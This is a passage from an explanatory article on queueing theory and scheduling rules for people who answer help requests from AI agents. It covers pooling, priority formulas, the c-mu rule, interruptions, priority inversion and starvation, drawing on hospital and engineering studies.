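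Pooling may also change how often requesters ask for help. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) found that pooling can reduce overall welfare when customers who dislike delay decide whether to join the queue. Similarly, if the wait is short, an agent that would have searched old orders for an answer may ask a human instead, and each extra request delays the others.

### Lost context and unclear responsibility

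Pooling can also slow down overseers of agents. The person who started an agent usually knows what its project is for, but a colleague may have to find out before answering. If any of five responders can take a request, about four in five requests go to someone other than the person who started the agent.

A fairly small delay cancels the gain from pooling. If a responder who doesn't know the project needs about 80 seconds longer per request, the average service time rises from 6 to 7.1 minutes, and agents in the normal hour get answers no sooner than with private queues. In the busy hour, 19 extra seconds would use up all the pool's spare capacity. An agent could shorten this delay by including a short project summary in its request.

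Some responders may skip the background reading, which saves time but makes mistakes more likely. If an agent asks to delete archived customer records, for example, the project's owner may know that the company needs them for a lawsuit, while a colleague may see only a routine cleanup.

Responsibility is also less clear when everyone can see a request and nobody in particular has to answer it. At Meta, engineers can ask a whole team to review a code change, and each member may think "someone else will probably review this." *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports an experiment on this problem with 12,500 engineers there. Half had their team requests handled as before. For the other half, software also named one reviewer, chosen at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable.

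Naming a person reduced the time that code changes spent waiting for review or under review by 11.6%, and reviewers did not spend significantly less time on each change. Changes that already had a named reviewer were not significantly delayed, although one developer had worried that the named assignments would take time away from other reviews. The experiment was randomized, and it is closer to overseeing agents than the hospital and supermarket studies are. But part of the gain may have come from choosing suitable people, since all three candidates were likely to know the code or its author.

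If responders can choose from a shared list, they could also take the password requests and leave the design questions. The California hospital had adopted its fixed rotation to stop physicians from picking the easier patients in the same way. Software that gives the next request to whoever becomes free prevents this and keeps the advantage of pooling.

### A named owner with overflow to the pool

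A compromise is to send each request to a named owner first and let others take it if the owner is unavailable. This also covers absences, which the 24-minute figure for private queues doesn't include. Without this fallback, requests to someone on leave would wait until that person returned.

The timing of a request's release matters a lot. Suppose that in the running example a request goes to its owner if the owner is free, and otherwise to the first available responder. Nobody is idle while a request waits, so the average wait is 3.3 minutes, the same as in the ordinary pool. But only 20% of requests arrive when their owner is free. Some others wait and reach their owner by chance, so owners answer about 31% of their own requests, compared with 20% if the software ignored ownership.

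Waiting briefly before releasing requests to other teams can keep far more of them with the team that owns them. Van Dijk and van der Sluis describe the Dutch motoring association ANWB, which considered linking its four regional call centres. Callers sent to another region when their own was busy would reach employees who knew less about their area.

| Arrangement | Calls answered within 30 seconds | Calls that overflow to another region |
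|---|---|---|
| Separate centres | 73% | None |
| Immediate overflow | 98% | 60% |
| Overflow after 28 seconds | 96% | 20% |

ANWB could keep most calls local because the separate centres already answered 73% of them in time. In the running example, responders with private queues would start on only 43% of requests within ten minutes. A rule that released requests shortly before a ten-minute limit would therefore probably send more than a fifth of all requests to other people.

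Overflow can also be limited to work that needs little context. *Pooling is not the answer* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2009) simulated two teams of five at 90% utilization, one with short jobs and the other with jobs ten times as long. Letting idle members of the long-job team take short jobs reduced the average wait from 1.4 to 1.2 minutes, although only about 5% of jobs changed teams. For help requests, this suggests letting idle design reviewers handle simple approval requests while design questions stay with the people who know the project.

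## Rules for deciding which request is answered first

In queueing theory, a queue discipline is the rule for choosing which waiting request a responder answers next. Five disciplines are common, and they require different information about each request.

| Rule | Which request comes next | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The one that has waited longest | Arrival time |
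| Priority without interruption | The oldest one in the highest priority class | Class and arrival time |
| Priority with interruption | The same, but a responder also drops a lower-class request when a higher-class one arrives and nobody is free | Class, arrival time and where the responder left off |
| Shortest job first | The one that takes the least time to answer | Service time |
| Earliest deadline first | The one with the nearest deadline | Deadline |

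Suppose four requests are waiting for one responder. In order of arrival, they are a 40-minute statistical question, a 30-minute check before an agent deletes archived records at the end of the month, a one-minute decision about a coupon that expires in ten minutes, and a two-minute question about time zones from a blocked agent. With first come, first served, the coupon expires and the blocked agent waits 71 minutes. With shortest job first, the responder handles the coupon and then the time zone question, so the blocked agent waits one minute.

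Earliest deadline first also starts with the coupon, but the deletion comes next because the time zone question has no deadline. The agent blocked on that question then waits half an hour while the overseer checks a deletion that isn't due for weeks. The rule does keep the longest overrun past any deadline as short as possible. When two requests are next to each other in line, the second finishes at the same time in either order, so the one with the later deadline should go second.

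### Cobham's formula for priority classes

Alan Cobham derived the waiting times for priority classes in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954). His example was urgent messages on a crowded communication channel. The derivation extends the earlier one for a single responder.

Take two classes, urgent and routine, and no interruptions. Urgent requests occupy a share ρ₁ of the responder's time and routine ones a share ρ₂, which add up to the utilization ρ. As before, R is the average time left on a request in progress, so a new request spends ρR on average waiting for the responder to finish the current one. After that, an urgent request has to wait only for the urgent ones already in the queue. By Little's law, these amount to ρ₁W₁ minutes of work:

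W₁ = ρR + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = ρR ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

A routine request waits for the current request and for everything already in the queue, urgent or routine. It also waits for any urgent requests that arrive later and overtake it. These bring ρ₁ minutes of work for every minute it waits, so

W₂ = ρR + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂, which gives W₂ = ρR ÷ [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

The same steps work for any number of classes. If σₖ is the share of time that class k and all higher classes take up together, then

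Wₖ = ρR ÷ [(1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ)]

*Priority Queues*, a set of Technion teaching notes, extends the formula to several responders, provided that service times are exponential with the same average in every class. A request has to wait only if everyone is busy, and the order of service doesn't change how often that happens. For the busy hour, the Erlang C formula gives a probability of 0.902. When all five people are busy and each takes six minutes on average, one becomes free every 1.2 minutes on average, so 0.902 × 1.2 minutes replaces ρR.

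If 10% of the busy hour's 48 requests are urgent, ρ₁ is 4.8 ÷ 50 = 0.096. The waits are then

urgent: 0.902 × 1.2 ÷ 0.904 = 1.2 minutes

routine: 0.902 × 1.2 ÷ (0.904 × 0.04) = 29.9 minutes

| Rule in the busy hour | Urgent wait | Routine wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Priority without interruption | 1.2 minutes | 29.9 minutes | 27 minutes |
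| Priority with interruption | Practically none | 30.1 minutes | 27 minutes |

Giving urgent requests priority also cuts the share that would wait more than five minutes, from about 76% when requests are answered in order of arrival to about 2%.

Routine requests are delayed so little because few requests are urgent. If half of all requests were urgent, the urgent ones would still wait only 2.1 minutes, but the routine ones would wait 52 minutes.

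Cobham first believed that his formula also held for a permanently overloaded system, but he corrected this a year later in *Priority Assignment* (Cobham, 1955). Priority still protects urgent requests in an overloaded system, but their wait is calculated differently. At 60 requests an hour, everyone in the pool is always busy. The 10% of requests that are urgent wait 1.2 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.4 minutes, while the routine queue grows without limit.

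### What the order of service cannot change

The average wait in the table is 27 minutes under every rule. This follows from a conservation law that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved for a single server with random arrivals. The sum

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + …

is the same for every order of service in that class. The reason is that a responder who is never idle while work is waiting gets through one minute of work per minute, whatever the order, so the total amount of unfinished work is the same too.

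*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) proves in a few lines that if each request's wait is multiplied by its own service time, the total is the same whatever order the requests are answered in. Suppose a responder answers request p and then request q, which was already waiting. Swapping them makes p wait longer by q's service time and q wait less by p's service time, so p's product rises by exactly as much as q's falls. The total therefore stays the same, and repeated swaps of this kind can turn any order into any other.

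When urgent and routine requests take equally long to answer on average, putting urgent ones first doesn't change the average wait across all requests. In the busy hour, 4.8 urgent requests each wait about 26 minutes less and 43.2 routine ones each wait almost three minutes more, so the total time saved and the total time added are both about 124 minutes. Shortening the average wait would require more responders, faster answers or fewer requests.

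Answering urgent requests first can save a lot of money. If an urgent request costs $10 for each minute it waits and a routine one costs $1, waiting costs about $2,470 an hour when requests are answered in order of arrival and about $1,350 when urgent ones go first, although the agents' total waiting time is the same.

The law can fail in a pool with more than one server. Dijkstra gave an example with two servers and three jobs that arrive together and take one, one and two minutes. If both short jobs start first, the long one waits a minute, and the sum of each job's wait multiplied by its service time is 2. If the long job and one short job start first, the other short job waits a minute and the sum is 1. The law still holds on average for the five responders in the table, because all their requests have the same distribution of service times and nobody knows in advance which will be long.

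### Answering short requests first

If service times differ and someone can tell which requests are short, the order of service changes the average wait. Virtamo's *Priority queues* gives the example of a copying machine, where people let someone with a single page go ahead of someone copying a whole report. The person with the report loses a few seconds, and the person with the single page may save ten minutes.

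In 1956, *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applied Cobham's formula to this rule by treating shorter repairs as higher priority classes. The same method works for the earlier example, where one responder gets eight requests an hour. Nine in ten of those requests take two minutes, and the rest take 42 minutes.

| Order | Two-minute requests wait | 42-minute requests wait | Average wait |
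|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Short ones first | 16 minutes | 79 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Short ones first, interrupting long ones | 19 seconds | 92 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

The last row counts the time long requests spend on hold as waiting, and assumes that the responder can stop and resume without losing time. Even without interruptions, the average wait falls by almost two thirds with no additional staff. This is probably the cheapest improvement for a queue that mixes password requests with design reviews.

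Answering the shortest request first depends on knowing how long each answer will take. An agent can often tell an approval from a design question, but may only be able to estimate the time as a range of minutes. *Single-Machine Scheduling with Interval Predictions and Costly Preemption* (2026) studies this situation. Its scheduler starts with the jobs whose longest predicted time is shortest. If a job is still unfinished after that time, its prediction was wrong. The scheduler can then continue down the list or alternate between the unfinished jobs in increasingly long turns, keeping the work already done on each. When an answer takes longer than its upper estimate, it would be natural for a responder to check what else is waiting.

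### The c-mu rule

Shortest job first treats a minute of waiting as equally costly for every request, but the costs can differ. Suppose request A costs $6 for each minute it waits and takes 12 minutes to answer, while request B costs $2 a minute and takes two minutes. Answering B first makes A wait two minutes, which costs $12. Answering A first makes B wait 12 minutes, which costs $24. B should therefore go first, even though a minute of waiting costs three times as much for A.

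In general, let cA and cB be the costs per minute and tA and tB the service times. Answering A first costs tA × cB, because B has to wait for A, and answering B first costs tB × cA. A should therefore go first if tA × cB is less than tB × cA, which is the same as

cA ÷ tA > cB ÷ tB

Each request's score is its cost per minute of waiting divided by its service time, and the request with the highest score goes first. A scores 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 and B scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so B goes first. Comparing two requests at a time also shows that score order gives the lowest total cost for a longer list. If a list is not in score order, some request is directly ahead of one with a higher score. Swapping those two lowers the total cost, and no other request's wait changes because the pair takes the same time in either order. Lecture notes from Dartmouth call this the interchange argument.

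Smith's rule, which W. E. Smith published in 1956 for a fixed set of jobs, ranks requests by c ÷ t, where c is the cost of delay per unit of time and t is the service time. Queueing theorists call it the c-mu rule because they write μ for the service rate, 1 ÷ t. When costs are equal, the rule becomes shortest job first, and when service times are equal, it puts the request with the highest delay cost first.

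New requests keep arriving in a real queue, so the rule needs a proof that covers more than a fixed list. The Technion notes prove it for one responder with random arrivals, using the conservation law. The total cost of waiting per hour is the sum over all classes of cₖμₖ × ρₖWₖ. Changing the order of service can shift ρₖWₖ between classes but cannot change its total, so the cost is lowest when as much of that total as possible falls on the classes with the lowest cₖμₖ.

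The rule is only approximately right for a pool whose requests differ in length. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a Georgia Tech project report, found it nearly optimal for a batch of jobs with uncertain lengths on several parallel machines. The rule also assumes that only a human can supply the answer. Wang and colleagues proved that no score calculated task by task is optimal when agents can also search for the answer.

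### When the cost of waiting accelerates

The c-mu rule assumes that each further minute a request waits costs the same as the last. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, argued that this is unusual in business. Customers expect a certain delay or have a promised date, and each minute past that point costs a firm much more than the minutes before it. As evidence that the cost rises faster as the wait grows, he cited the common practice of rushing orders that have waited too long.

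The generalized c-mu rule replaces the fixed cost per minute of waiting with the current cost per minute, which is the slope of the cost curve at the time the request has already waited. The responder multiplies this slope by the service rate for the oldest request in each class and answers the request with the highest product.

Suppose a customer is waiting in a chat for an agent to get a refund approved, and a wait of t minutes costs t² ÷ 10 dollars in total. The next minute then costs about t ÷ 5 dollars. If the decision takes six minutes, dividing by six gives the refund a score of t ÷ 30. A routine approval that costs $2 for each minute it waits and takes three minutes to decide scores 2 ÷ 3. The refund ranks below the routine approval until it has waited 20 minutes, and above it after that.

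Van Mieghem argued that the rule comes close to the lowest possible cost when a system runs near full capacity. His argument depends on the scores of the different classes converging, which he stated without proof. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) noticed this gap in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* and proved the convergence under a slightly stronger assumption about how the costs accelerate, so the result can be relied on for most practical purposes.

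*Scheduling Flexible Servers with Convex Delay Costs* (Mandelbaum and Stolyar, 2004) extended the rule to servers who work at different speeds on different types of request. Each server's own speed is used in the score, so a security engineer and an accountant who become free at the same moment may choose different requests. The rule doesn't require a forecast of how many requests will arrive. The proof again assumes that the system is near full capacity, and also that the servers' skills overlap enough for them to act together like one very fast server.

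The rule can perform badly when the system is not near full capacity, because it counts only the penalty for the next minute of delay. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) gives the example of jobs that carry no delay penalty until a deadline and a large one afterwards. The rule puts these jobs first only after they have missed the deadline. In simulations at ordinary traffic levels, giving them priority before the deadline substantially reduced delay penalties.

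The cost of delaying a help request often has this shape. An agent with ten minutes of other work loses nothing until that work runs out, so the rule would leave its question until the agent was already idle. The rule handles the coupon even worse. The coupon's cost is flat both before and after the deadline, so the rule would never choose it over a request whose cost is rising.

Sometimes nobody knows how the harm from delaying an answer will change over time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) considers human reviewers of social media posts, where the harm from leaving a post online depends on how many people are about to see it. That number is uncertain and can rise or fall, so a post that has waited for hours may matter less than a new one.

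### High stakes and no hurry

All of these rules require a cost per minute of waiting, which is the amount at stake multiplied by how much each minute raises the chance of losing it. If an agent suspects that a $5,000 payment is fraudulent and the chance of recovering the money falls by one percentage point a minute, waiting costs $50 a minute. The archived records can wait until the end of the month, so their cost per minute is zero for now, however much is at stake.

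The c-mu rule therefore puts the records last, which is right for now. If four other requests were waiting at a cost of $1 a minute each, doing the 30-minute check first would cost $120 in delay and achieve nothing.

The check still has to happen before the end of the month, and overseers with a steady flow of other requests might never get to it. A lecture from the University of Southern Denmark lists a rule that ranks jobs by slack, the time left until the deadline minus the time the job takes. A manager could move the records check into the urgent class when, for example, half a day of slack remains. In the busy hour a routine request waits about 30 minutes on average, so half a day leaves a comfortable margin.

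### One request that blocks ten agents

Ten agents may depend on one answer, such as a database password they all need. If each idle agent costs $1 a minute, the request costs $10 a minute. If answering takes six minutes, the request scores 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67, ten times the score of a six-minute request from one agent. A single-agent request should go ahead of it only if answering takes less than 36 seconds.

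This works only if the software counts all ten agents. If each agent submits the question separately, the queue contains ten requests with a score of 0.17 each, and none stands out. Merging duplicates before ranking therefore improves the order and saves work.

A request's importance is harder to see when the agents it delays are waiting for the answer to a later request. Suppose a responder has to settle a database design, which takes ten minutes and holds up one agent at $1 a minute. A two-minute question that holds up 20 other agents, also at $1 a minute each, can't be answered until the design is settled. The design question scores only 0.1 by itself. But the two requests together cost $21 a minute and take 12 minutes, which gives a score of 1.75, so the design question should go ahead of an unrelated request that scores 1.

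*Elements of Scheduling* (2020) covers extensions of Smith's rule to jobs that must follow one another in this way. The SDU lecture has a rule that is easier to apply because it needs no costs or times. It chooses the job that the most other jobs depend on, but it would put a two-hour review with three dependents ahead of a password request with two.

### The cost of interrupting a responder

In the busy hour, interrupting routine work for urgent requests would cut urgent waits from 1.2 minutes to almost zero and lengthen routine waits by only about eight seconds. But this calculation assumes that people lose no time when they put down a half-finished request and pick it up again.

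*Priority Scheduling in the M/G/1 with Preemption Overhead* (Ramakrishna, Peng and Scully, 2026) analyzes a single server that needs extra time to pause a job, to resume it or both. If another urgent job arrives while the server is resuming the old one, the server has to pause again and start the resumption over. The lost time lengthens the interrupted job, which leaves it open to more interruptions, and the added work can overload a queue that would otherwise keep up.

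In the running example, the five responders have 12 spare minutes between them in the busy hour. If each of the 4.8 urgent requests interrupts someone, the pool can lose at most 12 ÷ 4.8 = 2.5 minutes per interruption before the queue grows without limit. If each interruption loses one minute, routine waits lengthen from 30 to roughly 50 minutes, while urgent requests are answered only 1.2 minutes sooner. At that rate, interrupting is worthwhile only if a minute of urgent waiting does more than about 150 times as much harm as a minute of routine waiting.

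How much time people lose is less certain. A popular figure, from the field research in Mark (2008), is that people took 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work. On average they worked on about two other things in between, so the figure is a poor measure of how long they needed to regain their concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for software developers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. In the laboratory experiment in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, participants needed only about half a second longer for the next step of a simple task.

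Some people even work faster when interrupted. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 participants answered office emails, and in some rounds a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, they finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 when left alone, with no more errors. When interrupted, they also wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration and effort. The emails were simple and the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the result may not carry over to a responder who spends all day comparing designs.

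Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) cite evidence that people take longer to resume a task if they are interrupted when their mental workload is high. A responder who has just finished reading one of two designs is probably easier to interrupt than one who is halfway through comparing them.

Comparing the costs of delay, as in the c-mu rule, also shows whether a responder should interrupt their work. Suppose a responder has 20 minutes left on a statistical question that costs $1 a minute, and four other requests are waiting at $1 a minute each. An urgent request arrives that costs $10 a minute and takes two minutes to answer, and the responder would then need five minutes to get back into the statistics. Making the urgent request wait costs 20 × $10 = $200. Interrupting delays the statistical question by seven minutes and the other four requests by five minutes each, which costs $7 + $20 = $27, so the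 responder should interrupt. If the statistical question had less than 2.7 minutes left, finishing it first would be cheaper.

In a pool of five responders, somebody usually becomes free within a minute or two, so interruptions are rarely worthwhile. They make more sense when a responder works alone or when everyone in the pool is busy with long requests.

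## How urgent requests get stuck and routine ones are never reached

Answering urgent requests first doesn't guarantee that they get quick answers. Blocking happens when an urgent request arrives while every responder is in the middle of long routine work. Priority inversion happens when an urgent task depends on an answer that is waiting in the queue as routine. Starvation affects routine requests, which responders never reach because urgent ones keep arriving. A manager needs to know which failure is occurring, because the usual fix for starvation makes urgent requests wait longer.

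### Blocking and reserved capacity

Suppose all five responders are reviewing database designs when an agent asks about a coupon that expires in ten minutes. The question goes to the front of the queue, but nobody is free to take it. If review times are exponentially distributed with an average of one hour, a responder finishes every 12 minutes on average, so the coupon has a 43% chance of expiring before anyone is free. If requests averaged six minutes instead, a responder would finish every 1.2 minutes on average.

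If interrupting a review would lose too much time, a manager can keep one responder free for urgent requests. Say three design reviews arrive per hour, along with four urgent requests that take two minutes each. Ignoring the small load that the urgent requests put on the shared pool, the waits are:

| | All five share the work | One handles only urgent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, urgent | 2.8 minutes | 18 seconds |
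| Urgent requests waiting over 10 minutes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average wait, reviews | 7 minutes | 31 minutes |

The reserved responder is idle 87% of the time. Each hour, reserving a responder for urgent requests saves about 10 minutes of urgent waiting and adds about 70 minutes of waiting for reviews, so it is worthwhile if a minute of delay does at least seven times as much harm to an urgent request as to a review. The reserved responder can use some of the idle time for one-minute approvals, since an urgent request would wait at most a minute for one to finish.

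In the running example, reserving a responder for urgent requests delays routine requests far more than it speeds up urgent ones. Suppose 10% of requests are urgent and routine requests can never take the last free responder. In the normal hour, urgent waits fall from 43 seconds to about six, but routine waits rise from 3.6 minutes to about 77. In the busy hour, the routine queue grows without limit. Priority alone works better when requests are short and the pool has little spare capacity.

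Requests can also get stuck because something other than staff is in short supply. Li, Sun and Hong (2021), in *Who Is Next*, studied a Canadian emergency department where patients who had finished treatment kept their beds until a ward could take them. When these patients occupied many beds, staff began to favor new patients who would probably go home over those who would probably need a ward, because the first group would free their beds sooner. In a simulation, changing priorities this way shortened average waits for both groups. Similarly, a responder with several open requests, all waiting for the legal department, might do best to take a new one that they can close alone.

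### Priority inversion and inheritance

Suppose an agent is repairing a checkout page that has stopped accepting payments. It has to edit a settings file, but another agent has locked the file for a cleanup and has stopped to ask a human whether it may delete some old entries. The cleanup question is routine, so in the busy hour it waits about 30 minutes. The repair agent has no question for a human, so nothing in the queue shows that payments depend on the cleanup.

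Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, analyzed the same problem among jobs that share a processor. A low-priority job locks some data, and a high-priority job that needs the data has to wait. That wait is necessary and may be short. But medium-priority jobs, even if they don't need the data, can interrupt the low-priority job and keep it from finishing. The high-priority job then has to wait for all of them, with no limit on how long that takes.

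Under priority inheritance, a job that blocks others runs at the highest priority among them until it releases the data, then returns to its own priority. Priority also passes along a chain, so if a cleanup blocks a report and the report blocks a repair, the cleanup inherits the repair's priority. In the checkout example, the cleanup question would count as urgent, and its average wait would fall from 30 minutes to 1.2 minutes, while other requests would wait slightly longer.

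Sha and colleagues proved that, with priority inheritance, each lower-priority job can delay a high-priority one for at most one stretch of work on locked data. The proof assumes that jobs never pause themselves. Agents pause when they ask for help, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them. If the cleanup agent asks three questions before it releases the file, the repair has to wait for all three answers.

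Inheritance also can't resolve a deadlock, in which two agents each hold a file that the other needs. Sha and colleagues' priority ceiling protocol prevents deadlocks by refusing some locks before a conflict can arise. It also limits the total time a job waits for lower-priority jobs to one stretch of locked work.

To apply priority inheritance to help requests, the software has to record which agent is waiting for which. A simpler precaution is for agents to release shared files before asking a human, when they can do so safely. Marking every question from an agent that has locked a file as urgent would be a poor substitute, because most of these locks don't delay anything important.

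### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Priority inversion repeatedly reset the computer of Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that landed in 1997. Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, explains the failure in *What really happened on Mars?*. A low-priority task that handled weather data had locked a shared resource when several medium-priority tasks interrupted it. A high-priority task that distributed instrument data then needed the resource and had to wait.

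Eight times a second, another task checked whether the distribution had finished. If it hadn't, the spacecraft reset its computer. The resets didn't destroy data already collected, but they postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

The engineers reproduced the failure on Earth in less than 18 hours, using a recording tool they had deliberately left in the software. The operating system supported priority inheritance, but its maker had left it off for this resource to improve performance. The team turned it on, tested the effects on the rest of the system and sent the change to Mars.

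The team had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and they gave priority to other work. It occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. They had not tested the loads that occurred on Mars, where data rates were higher than expected. Priority inversions among agents could go unnoticed in testing in the same way, because a routine question gets a quick answer whenever the queue is short.

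### Starvation

Suppose an agent asks whether it may close the accounts of employees who have left the company. The question has no deadline, so responders put urgent requests ahead of it. If urgent requests alone fill the pool's capacity of 50 requests an hour, nobody ever answers the question and the accounts stay open. If urgent requests fill only part of that capacity but total requests still exceed 50 an hour, responders answer some routine requests while the backlog keeps growing.

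*Discrete Event Simulation Models for CT Examination Queuing in West China Hospital* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a milder case. The hospital's only scanner for ordinary CT scans was in use almost all the time. Emergency patients made up over a third of the total and always went first. General patients waited more than an hour on average, and 16.2% waited more than two hours.

One remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. Luo and colleagues simulated a rule for emergency patients under which the most serious cases still went first, but less serious urgent patients reached the same rank after 20 minutes and general patients after 40. The average wait for general patients fell by 13 minutes, and the less serious urgent patients waited 18.8 minutes. The share of general patients seen within 40 minutes rose from 35.2% to 75.8%. That increase looks better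 than the change in average waits because the rule raised general patients' priority at the same 40-minute mark. A simpler rule, which let in a less serious urgent patient after each general patient, kept those urgent patients' waits under eight minutes but shortened general patients' waits by only seven minutes.

Hospitals also use a fast track, which reserves some staff for minor cases. Lin, Patrick and Labeau (2013), in *Estimating the waiting time of multi-priority emergency patients with downstream blocking*, argue that without extra resources a fast track shifts the delay to middle-priority patients, who end up last in the main queue. A pool that reserved one responder for password requests could delay its moderately urgent questions in the same way.

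### Accumulating priority

In an accumulating priority queue, each class gains priority at its own constant rate. If a request arrives at time s and its class gains b points a minute, its priority at time t is

b × (t − s)

When a responder becomes free, they take the request with the most points. Haviv and Ravner (2016), in *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue*, credit the rule to Kleinrock. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins later derived the full distribution of waiting times for each class.

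Suppose urgent requests gain five points a minute and routine ones gain one. A routine request that has waited 30 minutes has 30 points when an urgent one arrives. After another 7.5 minutes, both have 37.5 points, and from then on the urgent request is ahead. If a responder becomes free before then, the routine request goes first. At these rates, an urgent request can overtake a routine one only if it arrives during the first 80% of the routine request's wait.

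Kleinrock's formula gives the average waits. With W for the wait in order of arrival, b₁ and b₂ for the urgent and routine rates, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ as in Cobham's formula,

routine wait = W ÷ [1 − ρ₁(1 − b₂/b₁)]

urgent wait = W − ρ₂(1 − b₂/b₁) × routine wait

W is 27.1 minutes in the busy hour. If 10% of requests are urgent, the routine wait is 27.1 ÷ (1 − 0.096 × 0.8) = 29.3 minutes and the urgent wait is 27.1 − 0.864 × 0.8 × 29.3 = 6.8 minutes. The table compares several rates, with waits in minutes.

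| Points per minute, urgent and routine | Urgent wait, 10% urgent | Routine wait, 10% urgent | Urgent wait, half urgent | Routine wait, half urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (order of arrival) | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 and 1 | 6.8 | 29.3 | 10 | 44 |
| 20 and 1 | 2.6 | 29.8 | 4.4 | 50 |
| Strict priority | 1.2 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 52 |

Ageing helps little when few requests are urgent. Compared with strict priority, ageing rates of five for urgent requests and one for routine ones make each urgent request wait almost six minutes longer and each routine one about half a minute less. When half the requests are urgent, routine requests wait eight minutes less and urgent ones eight minutes longer.

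Ageing also weakens the protection of urgent requests in an overloaded pool. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) proves that, as a queue approaches full capacity, each class's average wait becomes inversely proportional to the rate at which it gains priority. With rates of five and one, urgent requests wait about a fifth as long as routine ones, or about 24 minutes when routine requests wait two hours. Under strict priority, urgent requests would still wait only a minute or two. A manager who expects overload could limit how many points a routine request can gain, or use the variant in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020), where routine requests start gaining priority only after a delay. Neither adds capacity, so some routine requests would still need a different answer, such as a refusal or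 a later date.

### Do long waits harm low-priority patients?

Wessman, Ärnlöv and colleagues (2021), in *The association between length of stay in the emergency department*, examined 639,385 visits to two Stockholm emergency departments. For each triage level, they compared deaths within 30 days among the fifth of patients with the longest stays and the fifth with the shortest. After the longest stays, the odds of death were 49% higher in the least urgent group studied, 44% higher in the next group up, and 16% lower among the most urgent patients.

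The contrast doesn't show that waiting is dangerous for mild cases and harmless for severe ones. The sickest patients move quickly to intensive care or other treatment, so many of those most likely to die have short stays. Some patients in the less urgent groups may have been sicker than their urgency rating suggested, and old or frail patients need more tests, which lengthens their stay. Wessman and colleagues adjusted for age, symptoms and diagnosis, but had only a rough measure of other illnesses. Length of stay also includes treatment, so it doesn't measure waiting directly. Only 0.47% of patients in the least urgent group died within 30 days.

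The study is still a reason to recheck low-priority requests that have waited a long time, because some patients in the low-priority groups were at serious risk, whatever caused the extra deaths.

### Comparing rules by their longest delays

DeHollander, Karwan and Casucci (2025), in *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies*, simulated nine rules for a 30-bed emergency department. Average stays for all patients differed by only seven minutes, from 193 to 200. The 99th percentile, the length of stay that one patient in a hundred exceeds, differed by 59 minutes. Separating patients by severity showed larger differences, given here in minutes:

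| Rule | Low severity, average | Low severity, 99th percentile | Medium severity, average | Medium severity, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 170 | 325 | 263 | 483 |
| Strict priority by severity | 190 | 385 | 218 | 573 |
| Accumulating priority | 184 | 427 | 227 | 554 |
| Severity first, waiting time mainly as a tiebreaker | 188 | 393 | 203 | 497 |
| The same, with one physician who prefers minor cases | 188 | 407 | 213 | 546 |

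For medium-severity patients, treatment in order of arrival produced the longest average stay but the shortest 99th-percentile stay. Accumulating priority gave low-severity patients shorter average stays than strict priority did, but it lengthened their longest stays, which ageing is meant to shorten. The physician who preferred minor cases lengthened the average stay for medium cases without shortening it for minor ones. DeHollander and colleagues present these numbers only as an illustration from one simulated hospital, so they don't establish which rule is best, but they do show why a manager should check the longest waits in each class before choosing one.

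In another simulation, an AI system shortened waits for the most urgent patients but lengthened them for the next most urgent. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) modeled an Indian outpatient department with six physicians and 368 synthetic patients. The system checked medical histories and reassessed everyone in the queue every five minutes. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 36.1 when physicians saw patients in order of arrival. High-urgency patients waited 52.2 minutes, compared with 31.8. A simpler system that assigned fixed priorities at registration kept average waits for both groups to about one minute.

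The AI system had raised the number of high-urgency patients from 36 to about 178, almost half of the queue, and a group that large can't go ahead of many others. But the 52 and 31.8 minutes are averages for different groups of patients. They apparently use each patient's final label, so someone upgraded after an hour in the queue counts as a high-urgency patient who waited at least an hour. The simulation therefore exaggerates how badly the system served patients who were high-urgency from the start. A pool that upgrades requests while they wait should measure the time before and after the upgrade separately.

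### Whom emergency staff pick next

Staff don't always follow the official order. Ding, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, analyzed more than 186,000 visits to four emergency departments around Vancouver, where the chief nurse or an administrator usually chose the next patient. The guidelines set a target wait of 15 minutes for level 2 patients and 30 for the less urgent level 3. When both levels were waiting, staff chose a level 3 patient 57.1% of the time, partly because the departments had more than twice as many of them. When patients had waited equally long, staff on average favored level 2.

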